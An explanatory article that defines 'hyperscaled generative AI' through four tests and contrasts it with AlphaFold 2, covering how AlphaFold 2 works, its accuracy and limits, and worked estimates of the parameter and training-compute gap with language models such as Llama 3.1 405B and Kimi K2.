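# Hyperscaled generative AI: how it is defined, and how it differs in scale and risk from other machine learning

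## What "hyperscaled generative AI" means and why the definition is narrow

"Hyperscaled generative AI" refers to the largest general-purpose models that generate text, images, sound or code, such as those behind ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. Only a few organisations can afford to train one. The term distinguishes these models from domain-restricted machine-learning systems, whose inputs and outputs belong to a single field. The usual example is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence.

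People call both ChatGPT and AlphaFold "AI", so two people can disagree about whether "AI" is wasteful, dangerous or good for medicine and both be right, because one is thinking of the chatbot and the other of the protein program. ChatGPT passed 100 million users in under three months, according to the South Korean science minister whom Baek quoted in *Gov't to reveal policy measure for hyperscale AI industry* (2023). AlphaFold has fewer and much more specialised users. *Introductory Notes* (2026), which opens an issue of the journal *Dædalus*, reports that more than 3.3 million scientists in over 190 countries use it.

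### Some vocabulary

In machine learning, a model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. For example, an estate agent might estimate house prices with the formula *price = a × floor area + b*, where *a* and *b* are the parameters. Training means running the formula on past sales and adjusting *a* and *b* until the estimates are close to the real prices. Inference means running the finished formula on a house that has not sold yet. Each estimate takes one multiplication and one addition, which is two floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute is the total FLOP used to adjust *a* and *b*.

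Large language models follow this outline at a larger scale. *Unsettled Law* (2024), a paper on generative AI and the law, describes the best-known ones as having billions to trillions of parameters. They learn from trillions of tokens, the units in which a model takes in data. In text, a token is often a piece of a word ("unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able"). In pictures and film, it can be a patch of an image or a video frame. Some protein models treat each amino acid as a token, so token counts for a protein model and a chatbot measure different things.

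The chemical engineer Spotte-Smith points out in *Considering the Ethics of Large Machine Learning Models in the Chemical Sciences* (2025) that developers pay for training once or a few times, while the cost of inference grows with every query.

A "generative" program produces something new, such as a drawing of a cat, whereas a discriminative one classifies something that already exists, such as a photograph of a cat or a dog. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) treats the shift from discriminative to generative models as a change of era. In the earlier years of deep learning, researchers relied on discriminative models and used more than one design per domain. In the large-scale era, which the paper dates from 2016, they rely on generative models and increasingly use a single design for everything.

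The useful distinction between generative and predictive models is in their output, because language models also learn by prediction. Training hides part of the text and adjusts the model's parameters until it fills the gap well. A protein folds into a fairly definite shape, so a laboratory can check AlphaFold 2's prediction against it, whereas a request for a poem has no right answer.

### From data centres to HyperCLOVA

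"Hyperscale" was originally an infrastructure term. Engineers use it for computing systems that can keep adding processors, memory and storage as demand rises, and people associate it with companies like Amazon, Microsoft and Meta that run these systems. In this sense, it describes the hardware, regardless of what programs run on it.

In South Korea, the word came to describe the program itself. On 25 May 2021, the internet company Naver presented HyperCLOVA, a language model trained mostly on Korean, as "Korea's first hyperscale AI". Naver said the model had 204 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time. It also said that more parameters let a model process more information and perform more tasks, which is only roughly true because the data and training matter too. The idea already included breadth, since Naver contrasted HyperCLOVA with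 models whose developers had to gather refined data for each separate problem. Kang (2021), in the *Korea Herald* article *Naver unveils first 'hyperscale' AI platform*, put the new word in quotation marks and reported that SKT, Kakao and LG were also competing to build such systems.

Naver's researchers used the term more sparingly. Their 2021 paper, *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?*, has "large-scale" in its title, and the results in its conclusion come from a version of the model with 82 billion parameters, well under half the advertised size.

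A government definition followed within months. On 7 September 2021, the science ministry met with the big Korean technology firms to discuss AI that Koo's *Public and Private Sectors Collaborate to Build a Supermassive AI Ecosystem* described as expanded to "hundreds of billions to trillions of parameters" using large datasets and supercomputers. The 204-billion-parameter version of HyperCLOVA is large enough to meet this definition, unlike the 82-billion-parameter version.

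The English wording never settled. Koo's article, a machine-assisted translation, uses "supermassive" in the headline and "hyper-large" in the text. In April 2023, Kim (2023) used "large-scale AI" in *S.Korea plans to make digital platform gov't based on large-scale AI*, while Asia Economy used "super-large AI" in covering the same ministry's plans. UNPAN's *New Journey to Digital Platform Government*, a set of slides on the country's digital government strategy, went back to "Hyperscale AI". By then the term was also linked with chatbots. The minister quoted by Baek said ChatGPT was "nothing new", since it was the product of hyperscale models, large-scale data and computing power.

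The longer phrase, "hyperscaled generative AI", is less established. It has no standard definition, and nobody seems to have coined it specifically to exclude AlphaFold 2. A writer who uses it should therefore say what it covers or whose usage they are following.

### Four tests

The label "hyperscaled generative AI" makes most sense for systems that meet all four of these conditions: they generate content, they are general-purpose, they are very large, and few organisations can build their equal.

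| Test | Question | What kind of fact settles it | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | Does it produce new text, images, sound or code? | A property of the model | No, it predicts a structure |
| General in domain | Does it take requests from almost any field? | A property of the model | No, proteins only |
| Very large | How many parameters, how much data, how much training compute? | A property of the model and its training, set against a threshold that moves with the times | No |
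| Built by few | How many organisations could train its equal? | A fact about the industry | Arguable: a very large firm built it, but far smaller groups can build similar systems |

The class is narrow because a system must meet all four criteria. The biochemist David Baker adapted diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, to design proteins that bind to a chosen target. Those models are generative, but they work in only one field, so they don't qualify. A chat model that runs on a phone is generative and general, but it is too small.

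Unlike the other criteria, "built by few" depends on how many developers build such models. If another company trained a model equal to today's largest, the existing models would meet this criterion slightly less clearly, even though nothing inside them had changed. Something like this is happening. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (2025), from a meeting of AI safety researchers, reports that the number of developers at or near the frontier is growing, even though single training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

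Outsiders do not know the exact parameter counts of the leading proprietary models, a problem raised in the same talk. This makes a definition based on parameter count, like the Korean ministry's, hardest to apply to the models it is meant to cover. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the large technology firms, complained about the lack of disclosure in 2023, when OpenAI announced GPT-4 without revealing its size or training compute. Training compute and training cost are better measures because outsiders can at least estimate them.

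The four traits often occur together largely because of scale. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) attributes the flexible, open-ended abilities of these models to the massive scale of their training. It also notes that practitioners now train fewer state-of-the-art models. When models were small, a team could train one several times with different settings and keep the best, but this is rarely practical at the present size. Scale therefore broadens what models can do and reduces the number of developers building them. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), on copyright, counts scale as a separate reason why today's generative AI differs from older generative modelling. These are observed patterns, though, and cheaper training or better small models could separate the traits again.

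### The neighbouring labels

Several established terms overlap heavily in meaning. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, notes that "foundation model", "generative AI" and "large language model" differ in meaning, although many writers use them interchangeably. For brevity, it uses "foundation model" for all three.

The term "foundation model" came from Stanford University and refers to a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Scientists apply it well beyond chatbots. Spotte-Smith counts the AlphaFold family among the most famous foundation models, while acknowledging that the category has no exact minimum number of parameters or training examples. Ho (2026), in *Building an AI Polymath*, complains that most foundation models in science are narrow, and uses AlphaFold as the example of a specialised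 model. The term is therefore too broad for a definition meant to exclude AlphaFold 2.

The term "generative AI" should exclude AlphaFold 2, which does not generate media, but marketing has blurred it. The trade publication Drug Discovery and Development described a "generative AI platform" from the chip maker Nvidia whose models include AlphaFold 2. "Frontier model" depends on how a model compares with others. NYU's *Governance is a Grind* (2026), a report on a conference about governing frontier AI, explains the term as the most advanced tools and models currently available, so a model can drop out of the category just by getting old. Critics and social scientists use the plainest terms. AI Now writes of "large-scale AI models", and Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues write of "large models" in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They ask readers to see these models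 as a way of using information that other people have accumulated, rather than as intelligent agents.

| Label | Who uses it | What decides membership | Does it cover AlphaFold 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Stanford, many scientists, Spotte-Smith | Broad training data, adaptability | Often |
| Generative AI | Press, companies, lawyers | Output | Not strictly, though marketing sometimes stretches to it |
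| General-purpose AI model | European Union law | Range of tasks | No |
| Frontier model | AI companies, legislators, NYU | Capability relative to the day's best | Usually not |
| Large-scale or large AI model | AI Now Institute, Farrell and colleagues | Size | No |
| Hyperscale AI | Naver, the South Korean government | Size, with breadth implied | No |

"Hyperscaled generative AI" adds to this list by combining tests of output, size and breadth. The definition also includes the number of builders.

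### Two reasons to keep it narrow

One reason for the narrow definition is that a broad term lets people defend one kind of system by citing the benefits of another. The argument, which is seldom stated in full, is that AlphaFold is AI and has helped biologists, so AI is good for science, and society should therefore accept the downsides of AI, including those of the data centres that serve chatbots. The conclusion does not follow, because "AI" refers to a protein program at the start of the argument and to an entire industry by the end.

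Writers often use "AI" so broadly that readers could take AlphaFold's success as evidence for large generative models. The Fortune headline *Five years on, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold shows why science may be AI's killer app* (2025) credits that success to AI in general. *A new golden age of discovery* (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), an essay from Google DeepMind, moves from postdocs' use of language models to the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold 2 within a few lines, treating both as examples of scientists' use of AI. It does credit language models with a separate benefit, since one postdoc in three uses them for literature reviews, coding and editing. Neither text explicitly claims that AlphaFold's success shows the value of large generative models. AI Now directly accuses industry of promoting large general-purpose models as a turning point for science and so distracting from what it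 calls the "pathologies of scale", which include control by a few rich firms, discrimination, weak privacy and security, and environmental damage. It objects to the labels "foundation" and "general purpose" because they hide how much computation and data such models need, and therefore who can build them.

The other reason for a narrow definition is that criticism or regulation aimed at "AI" can also affect research that has none of the faults in question. In *The Dark Side of AI*, a talk at Heidelberg University, the biologist Jékely (2025) attacked the industry over energy, surveillance, copying and war, but listed AlphaFold under AI's contributions to science. Jékely used a table to distinguish narrow AI from broad AI, meaning large language models. According to the table, a narrow system does one particular task for a limited use. People know what data went into it, can test its abilities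 and predict its behaviour, and its energy demand is "acceptable". A language model takes on tasks and uses of every kind, and its energy demand has no limit. Outsiders do not know what data it was trained on, and nobody can establish the full extent of its abilities or predict its behaviour.

The rows on task and use case hold up well, but the row on behaviour does not, because a narrow system with a limited use can also surprise people. The same talk describes a system that was supposed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays but had learned to detect how the patient was lying, since the sicker patients lay prone. Several other applications the talk criticises, such as AI for seismic data and for identifying military targets, need not involve language models either.

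Spotte-Smith draws the line more carefully, between general-purpose generative models, whose use Spotte-Smith finds essentially incompatible with the ethics of chemistry, and chemistry-specific ones, which raise fewer problems. The second group includes some foundation models, since the paper counts AlphaFold as one. A model of the forces between atoms cannot produce racist text. Protein models often learn from open collections such as the Protein Data Bank, so the complaints about privacy, plagiarism and unpaid creative labour mostly don't apply to them. Resource use remains a concern because chemistry-specific models, though small compared with those behind chatbots, are large by the standards of chemistry. The argument depends mainly on how general a model is and considers size only when it turns to resource use, which suggests that a label based on size alone would miss much of what worries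 the critics.

A narrow definition also removes a common argument against regulation. In September 2022, ten industry associations opposed legal liability for developers of general-purpose AI in Europe. The stock example was a lone developer who writes an open-source tool for reading documents and then faces legal duties he or she cannot meet. AI Now dismissed this example as a caricature. Whether or not it is one, a rule that applies only to systems above a certain size would not cover the lone developer.

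### Is the comparison circular?

A sceptic can object that the definition is circular. If "hyperscaled generative AI" means the harmful kind of AI, then it does more harm than AlphaFold 2 by definition, whatever the evidence. Jékely's table comes close to this because it makes "acceptable" energy demand part of what makes a system narrow, so no narrow system could be found to have unacceptable energy demand.

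The four tests avoid the problem because none of them refers to harm. They sort systems by output, breadth, size and number of builders. Whether the resulting classes differ in their damage profiles (the kinds of harm, and how large, likely and widespread each is) is then a factual question. The answer could be yes or no, and it could differ from one harm to the next. This approach requires keeping a small, specialised system in its class when it causes serious harm, and counting it as evidence against the claim.

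Some circularity remains in two places. AI Now counts control by a few firms as a harm, but "built by few" is already one of the four criteria, so industry concentration cannot also be a finding about the class. Electricity for training is a milder case. A model that needs vastly more computation will nearly always need more power, so a gap in training energy follows almost directly from the size criterion. The size of that gap, and how much inference adds to it, still have to be measured. Harms such as fraud, bad medical advice or help with weapons don't follow from any of the criteria, so the claim of a difference by orders of magnitude can properly be tested on them.

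### The case against singling out the largest models

Some people who share the critics' distrust of the big firms think that a special category for the largest models helps those firms. Yacine Jernite, head of machine learning and society at Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting openly published models, made this case in February 2026 at the conference that NYU wrote about. In *Bigger, Better, and Shinier*, a talk subtitled in part "the misdirection of 'frontier models'", Jernite (2026) asked whom the word "frontier" benefits, arguing that a single frontier implies that bigger is better and that progress belongs in a few central places. Jernite listed other frontiers with different leaders, including training efficiency, transparency, speed, small size and particular domains (AlphaFold, for example). The talk also held that AI companies have an incentive to overstate both what their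 systems can do and the threat they pose, so on this view a warning about uniquely dangerous models also promotes them.

Hugging Face has its own interest here, since it gains when attention moves to open and smaller models. The point about flattery is still a good one, but it applies more to "frontier", which is a term of praise, than to "hyperscaled", which describes size. Jernite was willing to use the term "very large models" in the talk, and granted that larger and more expensive models have driven progress on the harder benchmarks for five years.

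A size-based label is harder to defend given Jernite's evidence that small models are catching up on individual benchmarks. Jernite put VibeThinker, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Weibo, level with Anthropic's much larger Claude 4 in mathematics and coding. These benchmarks cover particular uses, as the talk stressed, so a small model that scores well in mathematics may still be weaker than a large one at other tasks. But as small models improve, more systems will be too small to count as hyperscaled and too general to count as domain-restricted, and a comparison between the two classes will leave them out.

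## AlphaFold 2 as the standard contrast

AlphaFold 2 is nowhere near that middle ground, because it does only one job, which is predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years, but finding the sequence of amino acids is much easier. By 2021, biologists knew billions of sequences but the shapes of only about 100,000 different proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) described a program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence.

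The user enters a protein sequence as a string of letters, one per amino acid. The program returns the 3D position of every atom heavier than hydrogen and, for each amino acid, a score from 0 to 100 that estimates how accurate that part of the structure is.

### From sequence to structure

The program first searches databases for related proteins, mostly from other species. It lines them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one protein per row and matching positions in the same column.

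The alignment is useful because amino acids that touch tend to evolve together. Suppose positions 20 and 75 touch in the folded protein and attract each other because they have opposite charges. If a mutation reverses the charge at position 20, the protein may stop working unless position 75 changes too. Across many species, the two columns of the alignment therefore tend to change together, which suggests that the positions are close in space even though they are far apart on the chain. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, a 2022 review, describes this co-evolution as the information that alignments reveal.

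These databases are far larger than the model. Together they take up about 2.2 terabytes of disk space, while ten published versions of the model fit into about 3.5 gigabytes. One of the databases covers 2.2 billion protein sequences. AlphaFold 2 looks up much of the information behind a prediction each time it runs, and its parameter count doesn't include that information.

The next part of the program, the Evoformer, works on two tables, the alignment and a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein. A protein with 256 amino acids therefore has 256 × 256 = 65,536 entries in its pair table. The Evoformer has 48 blocks, which run one after another. Each block uses patterns in the alignment to update the pair table, and the pair table affects how the block combines information within the alignment.

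The pair table has to describe a structure that could exist in space. If amino acid A is 4 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 5 ångströms from C, then A and C can be at most 9 ångströms apart. Jumper and colleagues designed the Evoformer around such triangles of amino acids. To update the entry for A and C, it combines the entry for A and B with the entry for B and C, for every possible B.

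The structure module then uses the tables to position the protein's atoms. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece that can move independently. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module repeatedly turns and shifts them. In the notation of the paper's supplement by Jumper, Evans and colleagues, a rotation *R* and a shift *t* move an atom from position *x* to *Rx + t*. The module can temporarily break the chain, which lets it correct one part of the protein without moving the rest. A separate physics calculation at the end repairs any impossible bonds, with almost no effect on accuracy.

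Finally, the program feeds its results back into the network and repeats the process, which is called recycling. With three rounds of recycling, the network runs a protein's data through its 48 blocks four times, and Jumper and colleagues extracted the predicted structure after each of the 192 steps. For a protein called LmrP, the network found the right structure within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged the structure several times and needed nearly all the steps.

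AlphaFold 2 takes about 0.6 minutes to predict the structure of a protein with 256 amino acids and 2.1 hours for one with 2,500 on a single graphics processor (GPU) of the time, not counting the database search.

### Training data, size and hardware

AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures determined in laboratories. Training reduced the error in its predicted atom positions. Because a protein has no natural orientation, the error measure aligns the predicted and true structures on one small group of atoms at a time, measures how far off all the other atoms are, and limits how much any single large error can count.

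Sources disagree about how many structures AlphaFold 2 was trained on. When DeepMind announced its results in 2020, VentureBeat reported the company's figure of roughly 170,000. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the program and its training set in *OpenFold* and put the number at about 132,000. The lower figure seems more plausible for the published model, because Jumper and colleagues used only structures released by 30 April 2018, and the archive kept growing after that.

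The team also used a trained version of the network to predict structures for 355,993 sequences with unknown structures. They then trained the final model from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the archive. Training on predictions worked partly because the team kept only confident ones and made the task harder the second time, for example by giving the network fewer related sequences.

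*Efficient AlphaFold2 Training using Parallel Evoformer and Branch Parallelism* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) puts AlphaFold 2 at 93 million parameters. The published files support this count. They hold ten versions of the model in 3.5 gigabytes, which is roughly 90 million parameters per version if each parameter takes up four bytes.

The hardware was 128 cores of Google's third-generation tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip for machine learning. Some secondary accounts, including VentureBeat's, misreport this as 128 chips. Jumper and colleagues specify cores and explain that they processed 128 proteins at a time, one on each core. Each of these chips has two cores, so they used 64 chips. Cost or energy estimates based on 128 chips will therefore be double the correct figure.

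Training took about a week, plus four days of fine-tuning on longer pieces of protein. *FastFold* (2022) reports about 10 million training samples in the first stage and 1.5 million in the second. These 11 days cover one model. The team trained five for the final system, one to label the extra sequences, and presumably many earlier experimental versions, so the whole project used more computation than the usual figure suggests.

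Ahdritz and colleagues needed about 50,000 GPU hours to train their copy of AlphaFold 2. It reached about 90% of its final accuracy in the first 1,500 GPU hours, or 3% of the total.

### How accurate it is and who uses it

The evidence for AlphaFold 2's accuracy comes mainly from CASP, a competition held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet released. In the 14th round, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

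This error is a root-mean-square deviation, √(Σ*d*² / *N*), where *N* is the number of amino acids and *d* is the distance between the predicted and true positions of one backbone atom in each. The calculation excludes the 5% of amino acids that fit worst, so a structure can score well even if a small part of it is badly wrong. When the error is measured over all heavy atoms instead of just the backbone, it was 1.5 ångströms, compared with 3.5 for the best alternative.

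Other accounts use GDT, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many amino acids are close to their correct positions. *Where to From Here?*, a 2022 article, reports that AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on about 70% of the targets, and it treats scores above 90 as equal to experimental accuracy or better. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* refers to "almost 90 percent accuracy" without naming a metric, and the phrase does not mean that nine predictions in ten are right.

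The competition used only 87 protein domains (compact sections of a protein), but AlphaFold 2 was also accurate on a larger sample. Its median error was 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 protein chains that were released after the training cut-off and had no close relatives in the training data.

Biologists can often skip running the program because the *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, from Google DeepMind and the European public research institute EMBL-EBI, offers more than 260 million predictions for free. According to The Scientist, it now also includes almost two million predictions of protein complexes, in which several proteins fit together. The best available figure for its use is the 3.3 million scientists mentioned earlier.

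People still use AlphaFold 2. In September 2026, *Using the Whole Slice* (2026) described engineers' efforts to run it faster, including tests on an eight-chip TPU system. By then DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team, Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, although the database and prediction server stayed online. Other groups have continued the work, and Callaway and Naddaf (2026) reported in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* on an open atlas of predictions from a different program, ESMFold2.

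### What restricts it to one domain

AlphaFold 2's clearest restriction is its input and output format. It accepts amino acid sequences and returns protein structures. It reads letters as amino acids rather than as instructions in ordinary language, so a user cannot ask it to write an email or explain its answer.

Getting AlphaFold 2 to do a different job means changing the model itself. DeepMind, for example, retrained it on protein complexes to make AlphaFold-Multimer. A user can change a chatbot's task by typing a different sentence, so the chatbot's developer has far more possible uses to think about.

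AlphaFold 2's task also has a right answer. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told Randolph that DeepMind chose the problem because the company would be able to tell clearly whether it had succeeded.

AlphaFold 2's training data is public and well documented. DeepMind did not release its training code or alignments, which made the program hard to retrain, but Ahdritz and colleagues recreated both from public databases and the published description. Their version matched the original's accuracy. Other narrow systems may be less open, since a company could train an equally narrow model on secret data. A critic who values transparency should therefore check for it even when a system is narrow.

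### Where it goes wrong

AlphaFold 2 can give a wrong structure a high confidence score. Across 10,795 protein chains, the score's correlation with true accuracy was 0.76, which means it accounts for about 58% of the variation in accuracy. A high score is good evidence that a structure is right, but a researcher about to spend a year on a drug target would still want to confirm the structure by experiment.

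The program's accuracy also falls substantially when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large sequence databases, the average GDT score on the competition proteins fell by 6.1 points. Most predictions hardly changed, but a few lost more than 20 points, so the average understates how badly the program can do on an unusual protein.

Some parts of proteins, known as disordered regions, have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 has to return coordinates for them anyway. It usually gives these regions a low confidence score, but someone who ignores the score could mistake the image for a fixed structure.

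Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, but AlphaFold 2 produces what *AlphaFold 2 is here*, a blog post by researchers, calls a "static, final structure". Randolph notes that researchers still struggle to predict these changes in shape and how other molecules will bind. The output also leaves out much of a protein's surroundings. AlphaFold 2 can correctly predict the shape of a protein that folds only around a haem group (the iron-containing part of haemoglobin), but the haem itself is missing from the result. It is much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with different proteins. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, handles more kinds of molecule.

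AlphaFold 2 depends most on earlier laboratory work, much of it publicly funded. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, credits decades of experiments as well as earlier statistical methods. Progress was slow, and after all those decades experimental structures covered just 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, according to Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*. Still, few other fields have an archive like the one this work produced. Even for RNA, whose structure is a related problem in biology, the Protein Data Bank contains only 1,664 structures, so AlphaFold 2's success doesn't mean that the same approach will work wherever scientists would like it to.

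There is some evidence that a smaller archive would have been enough. Ahdritz and colleagues retrained their copy on 10,000 protein chains, under 8% of the data, and it scored above 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a peak of 0.83 for the full set. With 1,000 chains it scored 0.64, slightly above the first AlphaFold's median of 0.62 in the 2018 competition. But the models trained on these smaller sets didn't learn rarer structural features, and they still relied on huge databases of sequences and on a design that DeepMind had developed using the full archive.

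### Why it is an awkward opposite

AlphaFold 2 has a lot in common technically with chatbots, although it is the usual example of AI unlike them. Both use attention, a method of calculating how much each part of the input should affect each other part. Attention might connect "it" with the noun it refers to in a sentence, and in AlphaFold 2 it can connect two amino acids that are far apart on the chain. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a 2025 review, describes AlphaFold 2's Evoformer and structure module as transformers, the family of networks behind modern language models.

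The training methods overlap too. Jumper and colleagues hid or altered some amino acids in the alignments and trained the network to restore them. They took this method from BERT, a Google language model. AlphaFold 2 did this alongside its main task of predicting structures, and it has parts designed for geometry that a language model doesn't need. Still, anyone who attributes the dangers of large language models to attention or filling in blanks would have to explain why the same techniques are harmless when applied to proteins.

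AlphaFold 2 comes from the same industry that builds the largest models. Its developer, Google DeepMind, also develops Gemini, a family of general-purpose models that compete with ChatGPT. John Jumper and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2. In June 2026, Jumper announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, another developer of large language models.

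AlphaFold 2 therefore differs from hyperscaled generative AI in size and use. Objections to Google's power apply to both AlphaFold 2 and Gemini, but objections to Gemini's size, or to what people can ask it to do, mostly don't apply to AlphaFold 2.

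## How large the gap is in parameters, data and computation

AlphaFold 2 has about 93 million parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion, about 4,400 times as many. The gap in training compute is wider. Llama 3.1 405B used roughly 13,000 times as much as AlphaFold 2, and the largest estimate for a closed model is about 150,000 times as much. Developers often don't publish their training compute, so many of these figures are calculated from other information they disclose, and the calculation differs between a language model and a protein program.

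### Computation in a language model

A dense language model uses all its parameters for every token. A short formula gives its approximate training compute:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeated passes over the same text.

The 6 is the number of FLOP that training uses per parameter for each token. Suppose a parameter *w* multiplies an input *x*. In the forward pass, when the model processes a token, it multiplies *w* by *x* and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, which works out how to reduce the model's error, training multiplies the error by *x* to find how to adjust *w*, and by *w* to pass the error back to the previous layer. Each of these multiplications also comes with an addition, so the backward pass takes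 4 FLOP and the total is 6. *Estimation*, a methods guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, also counts twice as many FLOP for the backward pass as for the forward pass.

Meta disclosed in 2024 that it had trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The hardware makes this figure plausible. According to Epoch AI, Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Large training runs typically reach 30–50% of peak speed. At 40%, Meta's run would take about 67 days.

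The formula is less accurate for small models. The original transformer of 2017 had 213 million parameters and was trained on about 7.5 billion tokens, so the formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the difference comes from the table that turns each token into numbers, because the model looks up its entries instead of multiplying by them. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, this table holds only a small share of the parameters.

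### Why the formula fails for AlphaFold 2

If each amino acid counts as a token, AlphaFold 2 was trained on about 3.1 billion tokens (10 million samples of 256 amino acids and 1.5 million of 384). With 93 million parameters, the formula 6*ND* puts its training computation at about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is too low by a factor of at least several hundred, and probably more than a thousand.

The formula assumes that a model uses each parameter about once per token. AlphaFold 2 uses many of its parameters once for every entry in its pair table, which means 65,536 times for a protein with 256 amino acids. For the same protein, the triangle updates in each of the 48 blocks cover 256³, or about 17 million, combinations of three amino acids.

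*SimpleFold* (2025), which describes a protein-folding model built from ordinary transformer blocks, shows that models with similar numbers of parameters can require very different amounts of computation. For a protein with 256 amino acids, one forward pass through AlphaFold 2 takes about 30,900 billion FLOP. The smallest version of SimpleFold has almost the same number of parameters but takes 66.5 billion FLOP, about 465 times less. The largest version has 30 times as many parameters as AlphaFold 2 but takes only about a twentieth of the computation per pass.

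AlphaFold 2 also uses a lot of memory for such a small model. Its parameters would fit in about 0.2 gigabytes at two bytes each. But *FastFold*, which describes a faster way to train the model, calculates that the intermediate results of one kind of attention can take up more than 20 gigabytes for a protein with 384 amino acids.

### Estimating AlphaFold 2's training from its hardware

Hardware gives another way to estimate training compute:

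*C* ≈ chips × peak speed × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. DeepMind used 128 TPU v3 cores, or 64 chips. Google Cloud's *TPU v3* gives a peak speed of 123 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, using the 16-bit number format in which AlphaFold 2 trained. The 11 days of training are 950,400 seconds. With an assumed utilisation of 40%, the estimate is

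64 × (1.23 × 10¹⁴) × 950,400 × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Epoch AI's database also lists AlphaFold 2 at about 3 × 10²¹, but that estimate uses the same hardware figures and 40% assumption, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The 40% is the least reliable input and may be too high. It comes from the typical range for large distributed runs, but AlphaFold 2 uses chips less efficiently than a language model does. Machine learning chips are fastest at multiplying large matrices. *FastFold* reports that when AlphaFold 2 was trained on Nvidia A100 chips with standard software, matrix multiplication took up only 14.7% of the time. Even the paper's improved version reached only 6.02 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 512 chips, about 4% of their combined peak. Google's chips may have done better, since DeepMind designed the program to run on them.

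Two other calculations suggest a lower total. The FastFold team could repeat the whole training in 67 hours. If the chips had run at their fastest reported speed throughout, they would have done about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, but they probably did less because the first stage used only half of them. The second calculation counts operations directly. Multiplying *SimpleFold*'s figure for one forward pass by 3, to include the backward pass, and then by 10 million samples gives about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the first stage of training. This leaves out the second stage and the extra passes for recycling.

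One training run therefore probably took between 1 × 10²¹ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The comparisons below use the higher figure, so they are more likely to understate the gap than to overstate it. DeepMind also trained several versions of the model, but even six full runs would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 2,000 times less than Llama 3.1 405B.

### The sizes side by side

Many recent language models are mixture-of-experts models rather than dense ones. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters in total, of which about 32 billion are active for any one token.

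The *N* in 6*ND* should be the number of active parameters, because an expert that the router doesn't pick does no arithmetic. Using the total for Kimi K2 would make its training compute look 31 times too large. Running the model still requires enough memory for all the parameters, since the router could pick any expert.

In the table, "disclosed" means the developer published the figure, "calculated" means it comes from applying the formula 6*ND* to disclosed figures, and "estimated" means outsiders had to make further assumptions. The estimates for closed models are from Epoch AI. All ratios are relative to AlphaFold 2.

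| Model | Parameters | Ratio | Training data | Training compute (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | 93 million, counted by outsiders | 1 | About 11.5 million protein samples, disclosed | 3 × 10²¹, estimated | 1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion, disclosed | 1.9 × 10³ | 300 billion tokens, disclosed | 3.1 × 10²³, disclosed | 1.0 × 10² |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024), open-weight | 405 billion, disclosed | 4.4 × 10³ | 15.6 trillion tokens, disclosed | 3.8 × 10²⁵, calculated | 1.3 × 10⁴ |
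| Kimi K2 (2025), open-weight | 1 trillion total, 32 billion active, disclosed | 1.1 × 10⁴ total, 3.4 × 10² active | 15.5 trillion tokens, disclosed | 3.0 × 10²⁴, calculated | 1.0 × 10³ |
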